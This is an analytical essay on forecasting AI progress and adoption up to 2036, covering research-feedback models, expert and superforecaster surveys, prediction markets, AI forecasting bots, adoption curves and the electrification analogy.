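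The last objection is that since August the team has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, while a planner needs to know what will happen in the real world, where Anthropic has already delayed a training run and governments may do more to slow development. To use invented numbers, suppose there is an 80% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by 2030 at full speed, a 40% chance with a deliberate slowdown, and an even chance of such a slowdown. The planner's probability is then 60%. The method is defensible because it separates a technical question from a political one, but anyone who quotes the 80% as a prediction of what will happen has misread it. The two questions also interact, since alarming progress would make a slowdown likely.

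### Very different versions of 2036

Once AI does nearly all the research, the outcome depends mostly on whether the feedback can sustain itself. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips, so that its research speeds up in proportion to the efficiency of its software, but new ideas get harder to find. Economists describe the balance between these two effects with a number, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. After each doubling of efficiency, the company does research twice as fast, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

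If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if r is below 1, each takes more. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that AI takes over the research in January 2029 and that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Gain in software efficiency by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17-fold |
| 0.7 | 80-fold |
| 1 | 65,000-fold |
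| 1.2 | The formula reaches infinity in August 2033 |
| 1.5 | The formula reaches infinity in June 2031 |

In the last two rows, where the formula goes to infinity, real software would improve extremely quickly until it reached some limit that the formula leaves out. Nobody knows where that limit is. The 17-fold gain amounts to about four doublings in eight years, which is slower than software has been improving with people running the research. A company in that position would need more chips to keep up the old pace.

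The evidence can't yet rule out any of these rows. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), considered values of r from 0.4 to 3.6. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress that others would need to judge this for themselves.

The date on which AI takes over the research can matter much less than r, although the date gets most of the attention. With r at 0.7, moving the start from 2029 to 2032 reduces the gain by 2036 from 80-fold to about 33-fold. Keeping the 2029 start but raising r from 0.7 to 1 multiplies the gain by about 800. A ten-year forecast from this kind of model should therefore not be a single curve around a median. Someone who thinks r is as likely to be well above 1 as well below it should expect either very rapid change or fairly ordinary progress,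 and may consider her own median outcome for 2036 unlikely.

Measurements over the next two years could change how likely each of those futures looks. If AI does more of the research and the pace of progress rises from twice the old rate to three or four times, without a matching rise in compute, the feedback is probably strong. If staff report ever larger gains but the pace stays near twice the old rate, the steps that AI can't speed up are probably limiting progress.

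## Asking experts, forecasting crowds and AI systems

Causal models still require judgement. A forecaster has to choose a value for r, guess how likely a deliberate slowdown is, and decide how much weight to give each growth rate. She can rely on her own opinion or collect other people's. Collecting them means deciding whom to ask, how to word the question, how to combine the answers, and how to reward honesty when nobody will know the outcome until 2036.

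### Whom to ask

It is hard to get a fair sample of AI researchers, who seem the obvious experts to ask. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% responded, and 1,580 people remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who see new models months before anyone else, are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

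Company leaders see the models early too, but they have products to sell and money to raise. Superforecasters have no such interest and have shown they can put sensible probabilities on events, though mostly political and economic ones within a year or so. They may also know little about AI. Since each group has a weakness, it makes sense to ask several and keep their answers separate.

Opinions within a group can be less independent than they look. After METR reported in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, several prominent people issued much more alarming forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as part of a small world. If ten people who know each other change their minds after reading the same document, their new opinions are closer to one new piece of evidence than to ten. A forecaster can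 reduce the problem by collecting answers privately before anyone confers and by asking each person what evidence they used.

### How wording changes the answer

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The first survey described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid-progress scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's figure for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute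 first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

That was a mistake because two panelists with very different views could both answer 23%. One might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The other might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Only the second believes that an upheaval is a serious possibility. Critics pointed out the error, and in December 2025 the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid version. The corrected sentence is accurate but much less useful, since nobody can work out the panelists' own probabilities from it.

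The answer options caused a separate dispute. The lowest was "slow progress", so someone who expected AI to stall had to choose a future in which it does half of those programming jobs. The institute's researchers replied that panelists only had to pick the best match, which is fair. But calling that future "slow" may have encouraged people to expect more progress.

The format in which people give a probability can also change their estimate. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. The effect is probably much smaller for events people consider fairly likely, but anyone who plans to rely on a survey about rare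 disasters should ask both ways.

A useful precaution is to give different wordings to random parts of the group and compare the results, as AI Impacts does with HLMI and the full automation of labour. According to Portfolio.hu, the 2024 survey gave a 50% date of 2042 for HLMI, five years earlier than the 2023 survey, and 2098 for full automation, so the two dates were still 56 years apart. Eight years of progress in AI had moved the HLMI date by only 19 years, from 2061 to 2042. Readers therefore learn more from which wording the headline used than from the latest revision.

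### Combining the answers

Suppose five forecasters put the probability that AI will be able to do all office work by 2036 at 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 80%. The median is 10% and the mean is 25%. A third method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability of 14%.

The median doesn't depend on how far the extremes are from the middle, so one careless or attention-seeking answer can't distort it much. For the same reason, the 80% forecast counts no more than any other answer above the middle, though the person who gave it may be the only one who knows something. A planner who thinks each of the five is equally likely to have the right view should use the mean. The odds method gives more influence to people who are nearly certain either way, which is sensible only if they have good reason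 to be. Real surveys show similar gaps. In the 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, while the mean was 18%.

Pooling forecasts in some way nearly always helps. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other threats and tried to change each other's minds. The institute has since scored 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over the individual participants, a large gain for very little work. But pooling can't remove an error that everyone shares, and there was no sign that even the medians beat a simple rule that extended the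 current trend.

### Rewarding honesty before 2036

The Brier score encourages people to state what they believe only if they expect someone to calculate it while they still care about the result. Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 to address this. Forecasters in one group earn more the closer they come to the median forecast of a second group, whose answers they can't see. If they expect the second group to be honest and competent, their best guess at its median is usually their own best estimate of the truth. The organisers can pay them the same week, without waiting for the outcome.

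Reciprocal scoring fails when a forecaster thinks she knows better than the others. For example, a forecaster in 2022 might have privately given AI a 30% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but correctly guessed that superforecasters would say about 2%. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded her for answering 2%, although AI reached that standard in July 2025.

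Prediction markets reward accuracy with money and don't need a second group. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents looks like a probability of 20%. Over ten years, though, the price can be badly wrong and traders can still have no reason to correct it.

Prediction markets can overprice unlikely events that are years away, because betting against them ties up money that could earn a return elsewhere. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens by the end of 2036 costs 20 cents, and a trader knows that the true chance is 1%. She can bet against the event by buying the opposite contract for 80 cents, which will almost certainly pay $1. But if she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, $1 in ten years is worth only 1/1.04¹⁰, or 68 cents, today. The opposite contract is therefore worth 0.99 × 68, or 67 cents, and she would lose by paying 80. She has no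 reason to bet until the original contract costs more than 33 cents. If the question settled in four months, she would bet at any price above about 2 cents.

More generally, let d be today's value of $1 paid at settlement and q the true probability. Buying the contract is worthwhile only below a price of dq, and betting against it only above 1 − d(1 − q). A wrong price can persist anywhere between those two limits. The gap is 1 − d whatever the value of q, or 32 cents when settlement is ten years away and about one cent when it is four months away.

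An exchange can narrow this gap by paying interest on the money it holds, but good traders may want much more than 4%. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, a startup whose AI bets on the prediction market Kalshi, had made 6% on its initial $100,000 between June and September. For a hypothetical trader who needs a return of 20% a year, the gap at ten years is 84 cents. Skilled traders therefore have less reason than others to tie up their money correcting prices on distant questions. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting firm Preseen predicts that AI systems will soon dominate these markets. That should improve prices on short-term questions, but it wouldn't narrow the gap on distant ones.

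People are also less willing to bet on transformative AI because the payout may be worth little to them. After a catastrophe, the winner may be dead or the exchange gone, and in an enormous economic boom she would already be rich and need the money least. This may make the price too low, while the cost of waiting for the payout can leave unlikely events priced too high. Nobody can tell from the price alone which effect is stronger. A trader can sell before 2036 if others come to agree with her, but then she is partly forecasting what other traders will think in around 2028.

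### What the scored forecasts show

In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching olympiad gold by 2025, and experts gave it only 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute also scored forecasts for three tests of language models, covering competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long texts. Across the olympiad and the three tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

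Over all the scored questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts better only for AI, which advanced faster than either group expected. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

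Individual forecasters didn't beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A panel's forecast still needs a trend line beside it, and forecasters should be able to explain any departure from that line.

The most important finding for 2036 is that people's accuracy over two or three years gives little guidance on whose long-range view to adopt. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the scored questions with their views on risks up to 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. More evidence is due in 2030, when one of the questions will be whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts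 9%.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, scored 18 months of predictions, including the panel's and his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
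| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% task time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

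Todd had been more optimistic about AI than most of the panel on the first two rows, so they did worse than he did. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what leaders promised in six months arrived in six to eighteen months. If longer promises also took one to three times as long as stated, which nobody has tested, a leader's three-year promise made in December 2026 would be met between the end of 2029 and the end of 2035.

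Todd chose which forecasts to include and graded himself, sometimes loosely, as when he says that "about three" of his informal predictions from March 2025 were on track. He reports his failures, which makes the scorecard more believable, but the forecasts in it aren't independent tests. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would stay on its faster trend or return to the old one, and Todd often forecast something halfway between. When the faster trend continued, many forecasts failed together. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so the underestimates were mainly of capability and AI companies' growth.

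The worst miss was again in mathematics. According to Todd, respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Problems. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years after the survey. In October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems, using an average of three hours of its top model's computing per problem, as thezvi reports in *AI #189*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and Anthropic has since used its AI to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

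Todd, who follows AI for a living, had given only a 7% chance of AI solving a problem of this kind by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to get it right, with a July 2025 forecast that the critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". One correct forecast is weak evidence of skill, though, because prominent people make many predictions.

### What experts expect by 2036

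LEAP's most recent long-range answers on AGI come from a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its definition of AGI is fairly demanding. A commercially available system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. This time the figure is a probability, although the event being forecast is still a majority opinion.

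The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median arrival date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so the experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is below 50%. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the probability by 2050 is about 40%. Experts put a quarter of the chance before 2039, which makes the probability about 20% by then and somewhat less by 2036. These figures are rough, because multiplying one median by another doesn't necessarily match any panelist's view.

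The 2024 survey gave 2042 for HLMI, which sounds harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI because it includes physical work and allows no exceptions. Yet that date is eight years earlier than LEAP's date for AGI, even though the LEAP panel answered more than a year later, after a great deal of progress. This must be partly because HLMI only has to be feasible, while LEAP's AGI has to be on sale and convince a majority. Mentioning occupations may also have made LEAP's date later, if it has the effect it seems to have in the AI Impacts surveys.

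In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers using a looser definition of AGI, as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years, but 52.4% thought reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. The survey is small, but differences in optimism can hardly be the only reason some researchers say AGI already exists while others expect it around the middle of the century.

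LEAP also avoids the word by asking how much AI will matter. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. For 2040, experts on average gave 35% to level 8 (electricity), 24% to level 9 (agriculture) and 11% to level 10 (the rise of humans). The last two add up to a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but experts gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of them may expect AI to transform society before it meets the definition of AGI. But the first figure comes from averages and the second from medians, and for unlikely events a few high answers raise the average well above the median.

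Opinions changed slowly between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel's forecast of the 80% task time horizon at the end of 2026 became outdated quickly, because METR published a figure close to it on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

The median expert put an even chance on the horizon reaching eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters chose 2028. Going from May's 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, which would take until about October 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, or about February 2027 on the slower trend of seven months. The 2030 date looks like the kind of underestimate Todd found, unless respondents had reason to expect growth to slow sharply soon.

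The panel answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, and before METR's report on Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that some observers who were sceptical of very rapid progress have since partly changed their minds. LEAP's next survey is very likely to give earlier dates for AGI. For now, a forecaster should treat the panel's figure for 2036 as too low, but cannot calculate the correction from the survey.

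### AI forecasters

Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from a panel of superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while FutureSearch's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. AI forecasting systems are language models that search the news, collect data and estimate a probability. Some combine models from several companies and have the models debate the answer. Until recently, these systems were clearly worse than the best human forecasters.

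In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its continually renewed set of questions. Robert de Neufville explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that parity here means the scores are statistically indistinguishable. A year earlier he had written that the best models still couldn't compete. He now thinks they are close, though he also works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts.

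Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes how much the result means. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest too, but its main objection is reasonable. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and a model that sees the market price can score well by repeating it. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 scored worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. Copying a good price is sensible if the only aim is accuracy, but it doesn't help with a question about 2036 that has no market or an unreliable price.

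Two tournaments run by Metaculus provide better evidence. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world.

The other tournament, FutureEval, compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters whom Metaculus chose for their records. For a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes", the score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the bots' probability and h the humans'. A negative score means that the humans did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score as −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The probability the bots gave to what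 actually happened was therefore typically 18% lower than the humans' in the 2025 quarter and 0.3% lower in summer 2026. The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Individual professionals did better than the team result suggests, taking the top four places on the combined leaderboard.

Adding more bots made the team worse. With all 274, the score fell to −12.08, or about 11% less probability on what happened. Many of the added bots were poor forecasters, but even good bots may make the same mistakes because they are built on a few companies' models. After the spring tournament, the ten highest-placed developers who answered a survey all reported using OpenAI's GPT-5 series. If fifty bots agree on a forecast for 2036, their agreement may reflect the output of only one or two models.

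These tournaments test forecasts over a few weeks or months, and two things that help over that period are much less useful over ten years. The first is reading the news quickly. A bot can find this morning's news about a court case or an oil price before most people do, but the developments that will determine what AI can do in 2036 haven't happened yet. The second is favoring the status quo. In the spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions ended in "no", and the instructions for Metaculus' own bots included a reminder that the world changes slowly most of the time. That is good advice for forecasting the next three months, but it would have failed badly in 2016 as a guide to the next decade of AI.

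Developers also can't train bots for long horizons the way they train them for short ones. For short horizons, they give a bot a snapshot of past data, ask it about something that happened a few months later, adjust it and repeat this thousands of times. A ten-year test would need a bot trained on nothing from after 2016, but today's models have been trained on text about ChatGPT. Someone could train a model only on older text, but its answers about AI would not be independent tests. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting firm Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, although competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

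Policy questions are harder still because they are usually conditional. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones, apparently because the models didn't fully understand what a conditional forecast was. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think AI still trails top superforecasters on such questions.

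For forecasts about 2036, the low price of AI forecasters is a better reason to use them than their tournament results. For the cost of one human panel, a forecaster can put the same question to several models in hundreds of versions, changing the definition, units, deadline and order of the answers. She can check that the probabilities for 2031 and 2036 are consistent, and find out which change of wording moves the answer most, so that she can fix that wording before paying people to answer. If a model gives 15% to one version and 60% to another that should mean the same, neither number is ready to use in a plan.

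## Forecasting how fast generative AI is adopted

The forecasters in Todd's scorecard who underestimated AI's capabilities were still right to expect no large effects yet on GDP or employment. The commentator Richard Hanania writes that those who predicted very fast improvement in AI have been correct, and he is puzzled that large effects on growth and employment have not followed. A forecaster who knew exactly what AI will be able to do in 2036 would still need to forecast how many people will use it, for how much of their work, and with what result.

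### What counts as adoption

Three figures for American AI adoption reported in early 2026 differ widely because they measure different things. All three come from one Federal Reserve staff note, which TechInformed summarises. About 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, but most firms are very small. About 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, whether or not they used it themselves.

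A forecast therefore has to specify whether it is about access, any use, intensive use, reorganised work or measured productivity. Access at home is close to universal in a country like the United States, because anyone with a browser can open a chatbot without paying. Access at work also requires an employer's permission, and the 78% figure comes closest to measuring that.

Most headlines report the share of people who use generative AI at all. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* puts the share of American adults under 65 who use it for any purpose at 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share of employed adults who had used it for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Adoption is lower among firms.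 The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI in early May at 19.8% overall and 37% among those with at least 250 employees. Among firms with fewer than 20 employees, the rate had barely changed since December.

Intensive use is much lower. Generative AI assisted 6.3% of American work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did, and which they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but no task had a usage rate above 70%. They call this "widespread but shallow". Two people with the same job often do the same task, one with AI and one without. The pattern is similar within firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*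 (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing, finance and customer service.

Work is reorganised when a firm changes who does what because of AI, and nobody measures this well. In August, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who sign up for such a programme are probably keener than most, so both figures may be too high for small businesses in general. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes a survey for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation in which only 6% of the small-business workers who used AI said they automated workflows with minimal human involvement.

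The last step is productivity. Workers reported that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026. If AI assists 6.3% of hours, that work would have taken about a third longer without it. But these are users' own estimates, and a saved hour does not automatically become extra output. In the Chamber's survey, 28% of AI users said they used the saved time to avoid overtime, and 23% said they took breaks or did personal tasks. Executives reported smaller gains. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed about 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 89% said AI had not affected their firm's productivity in the past three years, according to the Japanese technology site @IT. The average effect was a gain of 0.29%.

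### Traps in the data

The Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about any business function. The rate was 10% in September under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one, according to EIG, an economic research group. The increase was mostly due to the new wording, so a trend line through both points would exaggerate the growth in adoption. Forecasters should specify how a forecast for 2036 will be judged if the question changes again, as it almost certainly will.

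AI companies' logs record what people did rather than what they remember doing, but a chat seldom reveals the user's job. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of chats in OpenAI's data were classified as editing written material, though only 2.4% of workers have occupations that include this task. Users in other occupations were presumably editing as part of other work, such as a legal brief or a research report. Logs also leave out people who don't use the product, and adoption forecasts are largely about those people.

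A third shortcut is to predict adoption from capability by scoring each occupation on how much of its work AI could do. These exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores implied. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy and compliance rules limit their use, and that people with more freedom in their jobs face fewer obstacles and have more to gain.

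Forecasters can predict AI adoption over the next few months without any theory by asking firms what they plan to do, but no firm has a comparable plan for 2036. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and about the same share were using it by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and 19.8% were using it in early May.

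### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

Adoption of a successful product usually follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly because few people have seen the product work, speeds up as users show it to others, and levels off once nearly everyone who will ever want it has it. The simplest such curve is the logistic,

A(t) = L / (1 + ((L − A₀)/A₀) × e^(−rt))

where A₀ is the share of users at the start, r is the early growth rate and L is the ceiling. The table uses invented values, with 5% of firms using a technology at the start and a growth rate of 0.5 a year.

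| Years later | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 10.6% |
| 5 | 39% | 21% |
| 10 | 89% | 29% |

After two years the curves are two points apart, much less than the jump the Census Bureau produced by changing its question. After ten years, nearly every firm uses the technology on one curve, while on the other it is a specialist tool. In practice the forecaster doesn't know the growth rate either, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart early on. If the lower curve grows at 0.64 instead of 0.5, it reaches 12.5% in the second year, the same as the higher curve, and the two differ by only a quarter of a point in the first.

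The American figures for any use also fit curves with different ceilings. A logistic curve through the first and latest readings, 44.6% and 61.8%, gives 54.5% for the third quarter of 2025 if the ceiling is 100%, and 55.1% if it is 80%. The actual reading was 54.5%, but a survey of about 5,000 people has a margin of error of at least 1.4 points, which is too large to distinguish the two curves. By the spring of 2036, the curve with the higher ceiling reaches 99% and the other reaches 80%.

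A logistic curve grows fastest halfway to its ceiling, so a slowdown should reveal the ceiling, but an apparent slowdown can be false. In late 2025 several surveys seemed to show that American adoption had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that the employment-weighted Census rate had fallen by a point to 11%, that a survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues had dropped from 46% of workers in June to 37% in September, and that daily use at work had barely moved in a year. A ceiling fitted to those figures would have been very low, yet the share of adults who use generative AI rose by seven points over the next three quarters. Surveys of use at work still conflict. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that Hartley's series shows a decline while Gallup's and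 Bick's continue to rise.

The ceiling, L, also need not stay fixed. The logistic curve suits a product that doesn't change, such as a refrigerator. But the number of firms with a use for a chatbot that drafts emails differs from the number with a use for an agent that can run the accounts. Estimating L for 2036 therefore depends on the capability forecast and on how far people will trust the systems.

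### Electric motors and adoption lags

If forecasters can't estimate the ceiling or speed of adoption from early data, they might be able to from history. The standard example is electrification, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when computers were everywhere but productivity figures were disappointing. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and they reached half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity growth then accelerated sharply in the 1920s, and David linked about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

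David attributed the delay to the layout of factories. A steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine, so machines had to stand where the shaft could reach, often on several floors. Owners who just replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a cheaper single-storey building. This required a new factory, and few owners would scrap an old one that was still profitable.

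*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (2003), a later paper written with Gavin Wright, adds that prices mattered too. Electricity became cheaper relative to other goods, and wages rose after mass immigration from Europe ended, so labour-saving machinery became more attractive. The forty years depended partly on the American economy of the time, so the figure doesn't apply to every technology.

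Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and 50% in 1919. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100%, gives 81% for 1929. The actual share was about 78%, according to Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). The curve would therefore have worked very well for a forecaster in 1919, when adoption was half complete, but would have been of little use in 1899.

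Generative AI in 2026 is about where electric motors were in 1899, judging by the share of work that the technology touches, which is the measure most like David's. Generative AI reached 6.3% of work hours three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, while motors took 17 years from the first power stations to reach 5% of factory power. The comparison is rough because one share is of hours and the other is of horsepower.

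*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over nearly two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag has been shrinking. Comin and Martí Mestieri later estimated average lags of 121 years for steam and motor ships and 7 years for the internet. The 45 years is the time until a technology first arrives in a country, though people sometimes quote it as the time a typical firm takes to adopt one. For generative AI that lag was close to zero in most of the world, so any long delay would come later, as use spreads within each country.

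The comparison with electricity is weakest for equipment. A factory owner had to buy motors, wire the building and often wait for a power company to reach the town, whereas a firm that wants to use a language model only needs an account. When the model improves, every customer gets the improvement at once. The need to reorganise does carry over, since a firm still has to work out a new division of labour. Constant improvement may even slow reorganisation, because a manager who expects much better agents in 2028 has a reason not to rebuild the department around those of 2026.

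### The case for slow transformation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor centre their argument on reorganisation. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect its economic and social effects to be transformative but to take decades, and they describe this as their median outcome without giving a probability.

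They argue that progress happens in stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. Researchers improve the models, companies build products on them, people start using the products, and organisations finally restructure to suit them. In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan says that the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

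One reason is that reliability has lagged behind capability. An agent that is right 70% of the time may always succeed on 70% of tasks, so that a firm can give it those tasks without checking the results, or it may fail unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, so that somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's group tested models from three leading companies over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

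Much of a skilled job also lies outside the part that AI speeds up. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, an essay from June 2026, divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that a team can answer for. Narayanan estimates that building is perhaps a third of the total. If that is right, making it instant would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast, because the other two thirds would remain. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect better models to eliminate that remaining work. They argue that once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can have the same decision, so people move on to harder ones. They also argue that society can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms.

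Their later statements concede more about capability than some readers may have noticed. The July keynote says the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also announced a research institute that will, among other things, look for early signs of self-improvement. But they don't think self-improvement in a laboratory would be enough to transform the economy. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where clinical trials can take ten to fifteen years and thousands of patients, however clever the drug's designer is.

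Sarma and colleagues call people with this combination of views "economic skeptics" and say they may expect economic transformation in the 2040s or later. One reason they list is the productivity J-curve, the tendency for firms to spend heavily on training and reorganisation before the benefits appear, so that measured productivity stays flat or dips at first. This makes flat productivity in 2026 hard for a forecaster to interpret, because she would see it whether or not AI were going to transform the economy by 2036.

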